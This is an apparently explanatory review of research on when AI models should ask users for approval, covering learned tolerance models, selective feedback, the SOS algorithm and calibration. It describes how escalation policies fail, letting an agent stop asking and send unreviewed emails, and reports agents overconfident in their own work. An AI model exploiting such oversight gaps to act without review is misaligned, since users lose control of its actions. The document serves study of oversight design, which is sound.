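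Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two surveys about sharing data, one on smart-home assistants and one on education, using 60 earlier answers from each person. On the smart-home survey with GPT-5, ARIEL's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for approvals was 87.4%. GPT-5 on its own, with the same history and the option of saying it was unsure, scored 80.0%. But ARIEL left 24% of the requests to the user, while GPT-5 left less than 2%. When GPT-5 had to answer every request, it scored 85.7% on those ARIEL had answered. Most of ARIEL's advantage on this survey therefore came from recognising which requests it could not decide from the history.

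The errors show how hard it is to judge similarity. The researchers examined 20 mistakes by a language model working without the rules, and 14 came from treating different things as equivalent. In one, the user had approved sharing contacts with parents and close friends, and the model assumed that sharing them with housemates was acceptable too. Of the 20 ARIEL errors examined, 10 came from a wrong ranking, often because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the record, and five occurred because the user's own answers contradicted one another.

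### A model of the user's tolerance

ARIEL checks whether an action has a matching precedent, while Ou estimates the probability that the user would approve it and accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. Ou's method assumes that the user has a tolerance f(x) for each action in its context, x. The chance of approval is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A tolerance of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval, 1 gives 84%, 2 gives 98%, and −1 gives 16%. This conversion, called a probit link, allows for some inconsistency in the user's decisions. For example, a user with a tolerance of 1 for an action would still refuse it about one time in six.

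Nobody can observe f directly, so Ou estimates it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. Each approval raises the estimated tolerance for that action and, by a smaller amount, for similar ones. Each denial lowers it in the same way. A formula called a kernel measures the similarity of two cases as the product of three parts:

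similarity = tool similarity × context similarity × time similarity

The parts are multiplied, so a low value in any one of them keeps an old answer from having much effect. Suppose two emails have a tool similarity of 0.9 and a context similarity of 0.8. Ignoring time, their overall similarity is 0.72. If one goes to a spouse and the other to 400 customers, the context similarity might be 0.1, and the overall similarity falls to 0.09. In Ou's example, refusing a command that deletes a database table makes the system more cautious about a command that empties one.

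The time similarity is exp(−|t − t′|/λ), where t and t′ are the positions of the two decisions in the sequence and λ sets how quickly old answers lose influence. If λ is 2,000 decisions, or ten working days for the assistant, the time similarity falls to 37% after ten working days and 5% after thirty. If a user stopped caring about small refunds in March, their February refusals would therefore have little effect on predictions by summer.

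For a new action, the model produces an estimated tolerance μ and an uncertainty σ. The predicted chance of approval is approximately Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), so greater uncertainty moves the prediction towards 50%. The system allows the action if the prediction is above an upper threshold, blocks it if it is below a lower one, and otherwise asks. With thresholds of 10% and 90%, for example:

| Situation | μ | σ | Predicted approval | Response |
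|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many approvals of similar actions | 1.5 | 0.2 | 93% | Allow |
| Same estimate, but little evidence | 1.5 | 2 | 75% | Ask |
| Many denials of similar actions | −1.5 | 0.2 | 7% | Block |
| A new tool | 0 | 1 | 50% | Ask |

These thresholds are the same for every action, but the cost rule would let an agent rename a file without asking at a 93% chance of approval and require a much higher chance before it deleted an important folder. A developer could keep Ou's estimate of the user's tolerance and set the thresholds according to how much harm each action could do.

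### How the model did in simulation

No public dataset records one person's decisions about an agent over time, so Ou tested the method on a simulated user. The simulation had 18 tools, eight levels of target sensitivity and seven kinds of task. The simulated user became more tolerant as trust built, then abruptly lost that trust halfway through the 1,500 decisions. The user was also much less tolerant of irreversible actions on sensitive targets when trust was low.

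In the period that included this change, the system decided 68% of actions without asking, and 97.3% of those decisions were right. A simpler version that learned about each tool separately decided everything without asking and was right 69% of the time. Both versions rarely allowed an action they should have stopped, so most of the simpler version's mistakes were blocking acceptable actions. Learning across similar cases also helped with writing a file to a test folder, a combination neither version had asked about. The full system decided correctly in 98.7% of these cases, and the simpler one in 66.7%.

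Ou expects such a system to eventually ask about 10% to 15% of actions, but in the simulation it still asked about 32% before the final phase and 36% during it. At 32%, the assistant would ask 64 questions a day, while its user has time for ten. The paper also reports 508 questions over 940 decisions, but those percentages would give about 315, and it does not explain the difference. The predicted probabilities differed from the simulated user's true ones by about 19 percentage points on average, usually because the predictions were underconfident for actions unlike those the system had seen.

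Asking inside the uncertain band was also supposed to make learning efficient, since an answer should be most informative when the system can't predict it. Ou compared these targeted questions with the same number of questions chosen at random. The system then predicted 76.5% of decisions correctly with the targeted questions and 78.4% with the random ones. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so the targeted questions may not have been worse, but they showed no advantage.

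Ou argues that this happens because the system stops asking about a kind of action once it becomes confident about it. If its estimate is wrong, or the user later changes their mind, it gets no new answers to correct the estimate. Giving old answers less weight over time does not make the system ask new questions. The same pattern appeared when the simulated user's trust never collapsed, with 80.6% for targeted questions and 83.9% for random ones, so the sudden change was not the cause. Ou attributes the result to a known weakness of asking only when uncertain, which tends to work badly when one answer is much more common than the other.

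The simulated user also fit the model's assumptions, with a hidden tolerance and random variation around it. The results therefore show that the method can recover such a tolerance, but not how well real people fit the model.

### What one approval can mean

These methods all treat an approval as evidence that the user accepts the action, but users can approve an action for different reasons. A user who approves an email with a contract attached may have read the contract and want it sent, or may not care whether it goes today or tomorrow. They may also assume that the assistant has checked it, or be late for a meeting and want the prompt to disappear.

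Suppose a user approves an email that sends out a contract. The record shows only "approved", but what the assistant should learn depends on why the user approved it. If the user read the contract, the approval is evidence about similar contracts. If the user was indifferent, they would probably accept similar emails too, and may not have wanted to be asked. If they relied on the assistant, the approval mostly reflects the assistant's own judgement, and learning from it makes the assistant more confident without any new information about the contract. If they approved in haste, the approval reveals very little beyond how busy they were.

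Groschupp and colleagues found signs that many approvals are not firm. After participants had made their decisions, the researchers showed them some of the model's decisions and its reasons. Participants sided with the model in 60% of the cases where they had allowed a request that it denied, but in only 27% of the cases where they had denied a request that it allowed. Both figures cover only cases where the model disagreed with the participant, and the researchers acknowledge that its explanations may have been persuasive without being right. Still, the difference suggests that a denial may be better evidence of a lasting preference than an approval, whereas Ou's model treats the two as equally reliable.

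A user may also approve an action because the task requires it. Yan separates what a task requires from what the user prefers, and gives the example of booking an airport ride that the user has requested. The booking is necessary, but the user may still want the agent to ask first. A user who approves the booking has no reason to object to the ride, but the agent would be wrong to conclude that it can book the next one without asking. One of the four answers Wu and colleagues offer, "yes, but ask me next time", would let the user make this clear.

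### How far "don't ask again" reaches

An "always allow" button turns one approval into a rule. The product then has to decide what the rule covers. After a user allows an email to one client, the rule could apply to that client, to all clients or to all email. Wijesekera and colleagues compared rules of different breadth by replaying their participants' answers. Each rule asked once for every new combination of certain features and reused the first answer from then on:

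| Features that define a new case | Questions per person | Accuracy for consistent people | Accuracy for people who decide by circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 3.8 | 95% | 58% |
| App | 9.1 | 94% | 64% |
| App and permission | 12.3 | 93% | 64% |
| App, permission and whether the app is visible | 15.8 | 93% | 64% |
| App on the screen, permission and whether the requesting app is visible | 16.9 | 99% | 67% |

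The narrowest rule required more than four times as many questions as the broadest, but was only nine percentage points more accurate for people who decide by circumstances. A more specific rule still relies on a single answer. The classifier reached about 80% accuracy for the same people after 12 questions, because it combined several of their answers with what it had learned from other users.

The first request may also be unusually harmless. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 79% of apps' first requests for a permission revealed no sensitive information, even though the user's answer would also apply to later requests that did. The same problem could arise if an assistant's first email only confirmed a meeting. The user might click "always allow" without thinking of contracts or price announcements, which the assistant would then also have permission to send.

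In Ou's model, an approval of that first email would have little effect on the prediction for a contract, and its influence would fade over time. A permanent "always allow" rule applies in full until the user finds and changes the setting. Meanwhile, the assistant no longer asks about email, so it gets no new answers that could show the rule was too broad.

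## Learning when answers exist only for the actions that were asked about

The approval record grows only when the assistant asks the user about an action. If the assistant acts without asking, no answer is recorded, even if the user would have stopped the action. Under this selective feedback, some mistakes correct themselves and others can last indefinitely.

Suppose the assistant asks about a kind of action as long as the user has objected to more than 5% of the ones it asked about before. Each week it sends ten emails to suppliers and makes ten calendar edits. The user would object to 10% of the emails and 2% of the edits, but in the first week they happen to approve every email and reject one edit:

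| Week | Supplier emails asked about | Objection rate on record | Calendar edits asked about | Objection rate on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 5% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The estimate for calendar edits started too high, so the assistant asked the user ten more questions, and the answers brought the estimate down. The estimate for emails started too low, so the assistant stopped asking about them and now gets no answers that could raise it. By the end of week 10 it has sent 90 supplier emails without review, about nine of them unwanted, and the record still contains no objections. This doesn't take much bad luck, since a user who objects to one email in ten will approve the first ten about 35% of the time.

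Designers may build this in on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a product could learn its approval rules from behaviour and, for example, stop asking about web searches if the user always approves them. The risk is small for searches, but the same rule for supplier emails would lead to the situation in the table. Ou's simulated approval gateway had this problem too, and its targeted questions did no better than random ones.

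### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) first named this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For the assistant, tasting an apple means asking the user about an action, and a good apple is an action the user wanted to review. Discarding a good apple is therefore a missed escalation, and tasting a rotten one is a needless escalation.

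Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result of this early work. Take any learner without randomness that would make at most M₊ needless escalations and M₋ missed ones if it saw the right answer after every action. To make it work with selective feedback over T actions, follow it whenever it says to ask. When it says to act, ask anyway with probability √(M₋/T). The expected number of mistakes is then at most

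M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The last term has two parts, each about √(T × M₋). The first is the number of random questions about actions that didn't need review. The second is the number of escalations missed because of wrong beliefs that random questions haven't yet exposed.

Suppose the assistant considers 10,000 actions over 50 working days, with M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4. With full feedback, the learner would make at most 14 mistakes. With selective feedback, the assistant randomly asks about 2% of the actions it would otherwise take alone, or roughly four a day, and the limit on expected mistakes rises to 410. This limit grows more slowly than the number of actions, about doubling when the number of actions quadruples.

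The user's possible rules determine how much of this increase is avoidable. Raman and colleagues prove that the best learner's expected number of mistakes in the worst case either stays constant, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T. Suppose the user wants to review emails to exactly one recipient, who could be anyone. A learner with full feedback can identify the recipient after one mistake. With selective feedback, some sequences of emails force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows with √T. If the user instead wants to review emails to everyone except one person, the assistant can ask about every email until one needless question reveals who that person is.

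These results apply when the user follows a fixed rule without error. Raman and colleagues also show that when the user's answers are inconsistent, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule still grows at roughly √T. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a learner for the error-free case that doesn't need randomness. All of these bounds count a missed escalation and a needless one equally, whereas the cost rule weights them differently.

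### The selective labels problem

Selective feedback also distorts measurements of how well a policy is doing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes this problem in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would miss their hearing only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from people judges considered safe. A model that looks accurate on those cases may be inaccurate on the rest.

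The paper's method, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. An analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge and removes those the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how often the remaining defendants and those released by the stricter judge failed to appear. This works only up to the most lenient judge's release rate, and only if the judges received similar cases. A developer could similarly use the weeks in which an assistant asked most often to test policies that ask less, but those weeks provide no information about kinds of action the assistant never asked about.

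Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it contains too few of. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this requires every case to have some chance of entering the sample, which is rarely true of human decisions. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes for that kind to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the judge may have acted on something missing from the file. Software that chooses at random which actions to ask about avoids both problems, because every action has a chance of selection and that chance is known exactly.

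A policy can also learn nothing from its own record when the record contains no errors. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) proves that a fixed threshold policy will stay wrong forever if it learns only from errors and the outcomes it collects never contradict it. This happens with the supplier emails from the second week on. The paper also shows that reaching the best policy may require some randomness, even when the best policy itself has none.

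### How SOS decides and learns

Kiyani and colleagues turn random asking into a working algorithm, Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking, or SOS. Their theorem says to ask when the value of support exceeds a threshold, but an agent starts out knowing neither that value nor the right threshold. SOS learns both while the agent works. The developer chooses a target α for the missed-support error and a small exploration probability μ. For each action, SOS then does the following:

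1. It computes a score s between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that a review would materially improve the action.
2. It compares s with the current threshold λ. If s is at or above λ, the probability of asking, p, is 1. If s is below λ, p is μ.
3. It asks with probability p. If it does not ask, the agent acts and SOS changes nothing.
4. If it asks, it records g = 1 if the review helped and g = 0 if it did not.
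5. It changes the threshold by subtracting η × (g/p) × [(1 − p) − α] if s was below λ, or η × (g/p) × (−α) if s was at or above it. The step size η sets how fast the threshold moves.
6. It adjusts the scoring model so that similar actions score closer to g next time, again weighting the answer by 1/p.

Dividing by p corrects for selective feedback. If μ is 5%, SOS gets the answer for only one in 20 low-scoring actions, so it counts each of those answers 20 times. On average, the weighted answers match what the user would have said about all the low-scoring actions.

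With a target of 20%, a step size of 0.01 and a threshold currently at 0.30, one action can have these effects:

| Score | Asked? | Did the review help? | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Yes | Yes | 0.302 |
| Above | Yes | No | 0.30 |
| Below | No | Unknown | 0.30 |
| Below | Yes, by chance | No | 0.30 |
| Below | Yes, by chance | Yes | 0.15 |

The fall in the last row is 0.01 × 20 × (0.95 − 0.20), or 0.15. This is 75 times the rise in the first row, because one discovery below the threshold represents about 20 actions, nearly all of which the agent took without asking. Questions that did not help do not change the threshold, but they still improve the score. Step 6 weights the score update by 1/p for every question, as the paper's text does. The paper's pseudocode for SOS uses g/p instead, which would ignore the unhelpful questions and only ever push scores up.

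Exploration takes up the user's attention. The assistant in the running example has about 190 low-scoring actions a day, so a 5% chance of asking about each one would add nine or ten questions, nearly as many as its user has time to answer. Lowering the chance to 1% cuts this to about two a day, but each answer then counts 100 times, so a single odd answer can move the threshold a long way.

### What the guarantee is worth

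Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of missed cases among the N actions that a review would have improved is at most

α + (1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μN)

The proof makes no assumptions about the actions or the agent, and the only randomness is in SOS's choice of when to ask. It holds however poor the score is, because a bad score leads to more questions rather than more misses. The extra terms shrink as N grows, and they shrink faster with a higher exploration probability.

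But they shrink slowly. If a review would improve 12 of the assistant's actions a day, N is 3,000 after 250 working days. With the settings above and 95% confidence, the formula allows a missed share of up to 77%, against a target of 20%. Lowering that limit to 30% would take about 75,000 such actions, or 25 working years. The proof therefore guarantees little in the first year for one person's assistant, although worst-case bounds tend to be pessimistic and the error settled near its target in the paper's experiments.

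SOS also puts no limit on needless questions. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), by the same researchers, applies two thresholds to an automatic check. Outputs above the upper threshold are accepted, those below the lower one are rejected, and the rest go to the user. The paper's algorithm controls both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

### Tests on four kinds of task

Kiyani and colleagues tested SOS on medical diagnosis, where support meant further findings about the patient; questions about tables, where it meant running a database query; household plans, where it meant details of the home; and competition mathematics, where it meant hints from a stronger model. They used three models from 2024 and 2025. As a baseline, each model decided for itself when to seek support. The table gives the share of cases in which it did so, followed by the share of helpful support it missed:

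| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 23% / 71% | 47% / 53% | 54% / 28% |
| Table questions | 76% / 11% | 46% / 43% | 30% / 63% |
| Household plans | 42% / 58% | 63% / 34% | 49% / 46% |
| Mathematics | 28% / 71% | 65% / 14% | 53% / 37% |

The models were poor judges of when they needed help. In diagnosis, Gemini missed 53% of the helpful support, the same share an agent would miss if it sought support at random in 47% of cases. Qwen did no better than random on household plans and mathematics. Gemini sought help with 65% of the mathematics problems, although help corrected a wrong answer in only 4%.

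The researchers then set SOS's target to each baseline's missed share and compared how often the two sought support. When SOS learned its score from a numerical representation of the task's text, it sought support less often than the baseline in all 12 combinations of task and model. A version that learned corrections to the model's own confidence did so in 11. Using confidence alone was unreliable, and on table questions with Qwen it sought support far more often than the baseline. In a separate test on diagnosis with Gemini, a score based only on the task worked as well as one that also used the model's draft answer, so an agent may be able to decide before doing the work whether to ask.

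The baseline was sometimes no better than chance, so beating it is a modest achievement, and most of the targets were loose. A user willing to miss 10% of important actions learns little from a comparison at a target of 53%. The support also came from datasets, tools and another model, whereas a user may tire of answering questions.

Another problem is that SOS counts the improvements from support but not the harm. In diagnosis, support corrected 10.6% of Qwen's answers, yet Qwen's accuracy fell slightly, from 37.4% to 36.9%. Support must therefore have turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in about 11% of all cases, but SOS would keep seeking it. A human reviewer does similar harm by hastily rejecting a harmless action. If that action had a low score and SOS records the rejection as a helpful review, it counts the mistake 20 times.

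### Rare and serious actions

Exploration is usually dangerous in settings with selective feedback. For example, a court that wanted to learn about high-risk defendants would have to release some of them. The assistant can explore more safely by asking the user about an action, such as sending an email, before taking it. Asking takes a minute of the user's time and may delay the task, but the danger comes from the actions the assistant takes without asking.

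SOS limits an average, so it can meet its target while missing every instance of an uncommon kind of action. Suppose the assistant changes the access rights to a client's files twice a month and scores these changes as safe. At a 5% exploration probability, it would ask about one change every ten months on average. It would make the others without asking, and one of them might expose confidential documents. Since the weighting uses each action's own probability, a developer could have the assistant explore more often, or always ask, where a mistake would be serious.

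Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents for which a single mistake may be irreparable. They measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of averaging them. An assistant that is 99.99% safe on each action also averages 99.99%, but it has only about a 0.7% chance of getting through 50,000 actions, or 250 working days, without a catastrophe.

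Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in the standard setting, where catastrophes don't occur, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Under this rule, the assistant would be certain to ask about its first change to access rights, whereas SOS might have given it only a 5% chance of asking. The rule's weak point is its measure of closeness, since a change that exposes a confidential folder may look much like one that shares a lunch menu.

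### Undo, complaints and later review

Users also show what they wanted after the assistant acts alone, without it having to ask more questions. They undo edits, complain, or give a standing instruction such as "Don't do this again", which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends collecting as feedback. In the opening example, one angry reply from a supplier could lead the user to correct the assistant in week 2.

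But a user who doesn't object to an action hasn't necessarily approved of it. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for data in which only some of the positive cases are labeled and every other case is unlabeled. Whether a case gets a label may depend on the case itself. For example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how bad the symptoms are and whether they can afford the visit. Similarly, a user will hear about a wrong email from its recipient but may never notice a misfiled document.

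A developer who knows how likely each kind of problem is to draw a complaint can correct the complaint counts by dividing by that probability, as SOS does with its questions. If users complain about 80% of bad emails, eight complaints suggest ten bad emails. If they complain about 5% of misfiled documents, two complaints suggest 40 misfiled documents. But SOS sets its own probabilities, whereas a developer has to estimate how often users complain and can't do that from complaints alone. A developer who counts undos has the same problem, and users can't undo the irreversible actions that matter most.

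Later review of a random sample can fill this gap. At the end of the day, the assistant might show the user five of the actions it took alone and ask whether they would have wanted to see each one first. The sampling probability is known, so the answers can be weighted in the same way. The user also answers at a convenient time rather than in the middle of other work, and the sample works as an audit. Because the review happens after the fact, it suits reversible actions best. The user may also know by then how an action turned out, and someone who has seen a supplier accept a price may forget that they would have wanted to check it.

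## Whether the predicted probabilities can be trusted

A developer can use random questions and later reviews to get a fair sample of the user's answers and check how good the assistant's predictions are. As the earlier example of 200 actions showed, accuracy is a poor measure when objections are rare, and a better policy can even score lower on it. Suppose the assistant considers 1,000 actions in a working week and the user would object to 30. A policy that always acts is 97% accurate but misses all 30. A policy that asks about 60 actions and catches 24 of the 30 is only 95.8% accurate, because it also asks 36 needless questions. If a review takes one minute and an unwanted action takes up 20 minutes of the user's time, the user loses 600 minutes under the first policy and 180 under the second.

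The cost rule compares each action's predicted chance of objection with a threshold, which is 5% at these costs. A developer therefore needs to know whether the user objects to about 3% of the actions that the assistant rates at 3%.

### Measuring calibration

To check this, a developer groups actions with similar predictions and compares each group's predicted rate with the observed one. A reliability diagram plots one rate against the other, so a perfectly calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. The same comparison as a table might look like this for the 1,000 actions:

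| Predicted chance of objection | Actions | Objections | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 3% | 150 | 12 | 8% | 5 points |
| 10% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 10 points |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 points |

Two common measures each reduce such a table to one number, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each group. Here it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.03 × 10, or 1.45 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened, counting an objection as 1 and an approval as 0. Here it is 0.0253.

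Both numbers look good, but the error in the second row loses the user time. The assistant takes those 150 actions without asking because the predicted 3% is below the threshold, although the user would object to 8% of them. Asking about all 150 would take 150 minutes and prevent 240 minutes of losses. The gap in the third row is larger but harmless, because the assistant should ask at either 10% or 20%. Correcting the second row would save the user 90 minutes but lower the Brier score only to 0.0249.

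Computing ECE the usual way would hide the mistake further. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), for example, uses ten groups of equal width, starting with 0–10%. The first two rows would then fall into one group with a predicted rate of 1.3% and an observed rate of 1.7%, and the ECE would drop to 0.65 points. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists among ECE's weaknesses that it depends on the number of groups and gives noisy results for groups with few cases. With a 5% threshold, a developer should use narrow groups around 5% and look at each one.

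Predicting the overall rate, 3%, for every action would give an ECE of zero here and a Brier score of 0.0291, which is worse than the table's. But as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a constant prediction would not distinguish one case from another. Researchers therefore often also report AUC, or AUROC, which measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen action the user objected to has a higher score than a randomly chosen one they approved, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

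The low end of the scale is also the hardest to check. A developer needs 59 approvals in a row to be 95% confident that the objection rate for a kind of action is below 5%. If the assistant asked about a random 5% of the actions in the second row, it would get about eight answers a week, and in about half the weeks all of them would be approvals.

### Agents' confidence in their own work

The easiest way to get a probability is to have the agent state one, but agents tend to be overconfident. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), GPT-5.1 reported its confidence while shopping, doing simulated household tasks and using copies of real websites. It succeeded less often than its confidence implied on every benchmark and with every prompting method, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 24 and 66 percentage points. In *Agentic Uncertainty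 Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had finished its tasks predicted success 77% of the time but had succeeded in 22%. Prompting agents to look for bugs in the work reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Training can improve calibration more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for stating, at each step, a confidence that matched whether the whole task eventually succeeded. In a simulated household, this cut the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 42 points to below 12 without making it worse at the tasks.

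An agent's stated confidence that it will complete a task can't be used to estimate the chance that the user will object, however well calibrated that confidence is. For example, an agent can be rightly certain that it will succeed in sending an announcement to 400 customers without knowing whether the user wants it sent.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Even a correct probability does not show whether asking would make later decisions easier. Suppose the assistant is about to email an invoice, and the chance that the user would object is 20%. This could be true for three different reasons:

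| Source of the 20% | What reduces it | Chance of objection to the next invoice, after one approval |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the task: one invoice in five is out of date | Checking the file, or asking someone who knows | 20% until someone checks |
| This user's preference: one user in five never wants invoices sent by email | Asking the user | 0% |
| An unsettled preference: this user objects on about one day in five | Nothing, beyond the invoice in question | 20% |

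Asking is most useful for the second kind, because one answer also covers later invoices. For the first kind, the assistant can often find the fact without interrupting anyone, and the user may not know it. For the third, the user's answer settles today's invoice, but the assistant would have to keep asking about later ones, because more answers would make the 20% estimate more precise without lowering it.

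A single confidence score mixes these sources. Matsnev separated two of them by having agents rate their confidence in the next action separately from how much the user's request left open. Agents gave the second rating before choosing the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and had to ask for clarification if it reached 0.5. In household tasks where half of the instructions lacked an object or a location, this improved the F1 score for asking at the right time by 73% over a single score, averaged across five models. Average task success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, possibly because reporting more scores distracted the agents somewhat.

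People's preferences are often unstable when a choice is close. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 74% of cases where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

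Neither study involved approving an agent's actions, but borderline actions probably produce similar inconsistency. If a user departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, a system that always predicts the usual answer will be right only 85% of the time. A better model or a longer record could remove only the errors beyond that 15%.

### How eight models decide to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most scenarios included a hint about how reliable a prediction would be, such as the share of applicants with a credit score above 700 who got their loans.

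All the models escalated less when the hint indicated higher accuracy. The accuracy at which they would escalate half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

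To estimate each model's confidence in its own accuracy, the researchers measured how often it escalated without the hint, then found the accuracy stated in the hint at which it had escalated equally often. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold for escalating with and without a hint, which is hard to verify.

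GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but this average hid larger errors. The estimate was up to 38 points too low for some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high for some comments. Overconfidence did not make a model act more readily. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, but was among the models that escalated most.

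DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss, because it shifts the agent's effective threshold. For example, an assistant that underestimates every chance of objection by five percentage points will ask only when the true chance reaches 10%, instead of 5%. It will then skip some one-minute reviews even though acting without them loses the user almost two minutes on average.

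### Prompting and fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to make two of the models follow the right threshold for a case where an error costs four times as much as a review. The correct policy is to escalate whenever the stated accuracy is below 75%. The models made this many correct choices:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint about accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Also told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
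| Also given more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change helped Qwen much on its own, so stating the costs in the prompt is not a reliable fix. Even with the best combination, more than one in eight decisions were wrong.

Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. They used three of the datasets for training and kept the film ratings for testing. The trained model made the right choice in every test on the film ratings, at cost ratios from 2 to 50.

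Without the hint, the same model was right about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans, both of which it had seen in training. It still followed the taught steps, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and tended to be too optimistic. The 84% overstates how well the model did, because at a cost ratio of 50 almost any plausible accuracy leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

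The result shows that a model can learn to apply the cost rule to a probability and carry the method over to a new subject, but not that it can work out the probability itself. The film test involved individual tastes, but the hint came from a statistical model of many people's ratings, and a choice was correct if the model escalated when the hint indicated it should. Predicting which film the person preferred was a separate step. For a private preference, such as whether this user wants to see emails to a landlord, there is no such hint until someone calculates one from the user's own answers. An assistant that applies the rule perfectly could still ask at the wrong times if its estimate of the user's preference is wrong.

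### Rescaling the scores

If a predictor ranks actions well but its probabilities are too extreme, a developer can correct the probabilities without retraining the predictor. Temperature scaling converts each probability to its log-odds, divides by a number T and converts the result back to a probability. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of cases with known answers. With a T of 3.27, a prediction of 95% becomes 71%, and 5% becomes 29%.

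*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied temperature scaling to a model that decides when an assistant should offer help. Scaling reduced the model's expected calibration error from 34 to 23 percentage points and its Brier score from 0.310 to 0.259. The ranking of its predictions did not change, so its AUC stayed at 0.703. Its decisions did not change either, because the model offered help when the probability was above 50%, and temperature scaling never moves a prediction across 50%.

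If the same correction were applied with a 5% threshold, an action would need an original prediction below about 0.007% to stay under the threshold, so the assistant might end up asking about nearly everything. Much of the remaining error in the study probably came from a change in the base rate, which a single T cannot correct for. Help was appropriate in 55% of the cases used to fit T but only about 34% of the test cases.

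Platt scaling can also correct a wrong base rate, because it can shift all the log-odds up or down. Isotonic regression is more flexible still, but it needs more answers. It replaces scores with observed rates and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower rate. These corrections matter especially when a developer has trained the predictor on equal numbers of approvals and objections to help it learn from rare cases, a practice that *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* examines. The predictor can then assign a 50% chance of objection to an ordinary action whose real chance is 3%.

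### Borrowing answers from other users

One person's record is often too short for any of these repairs. If the user has approved all ten supplier emails so far, the observed objection rate is 0%, which is almost certainly too low. The assistant can start from other users' answers and let the person's own answers gradually outweigh them. Suppose other users object to 8% of such emails, and the developer weights this rate as 50 answers. After ten approvals, the estimate is 4/60, or 6.7%, so the assistant keeps asking. It would take about 30 approvals in a row, including the first ten, to bring the estimate down to 5%.

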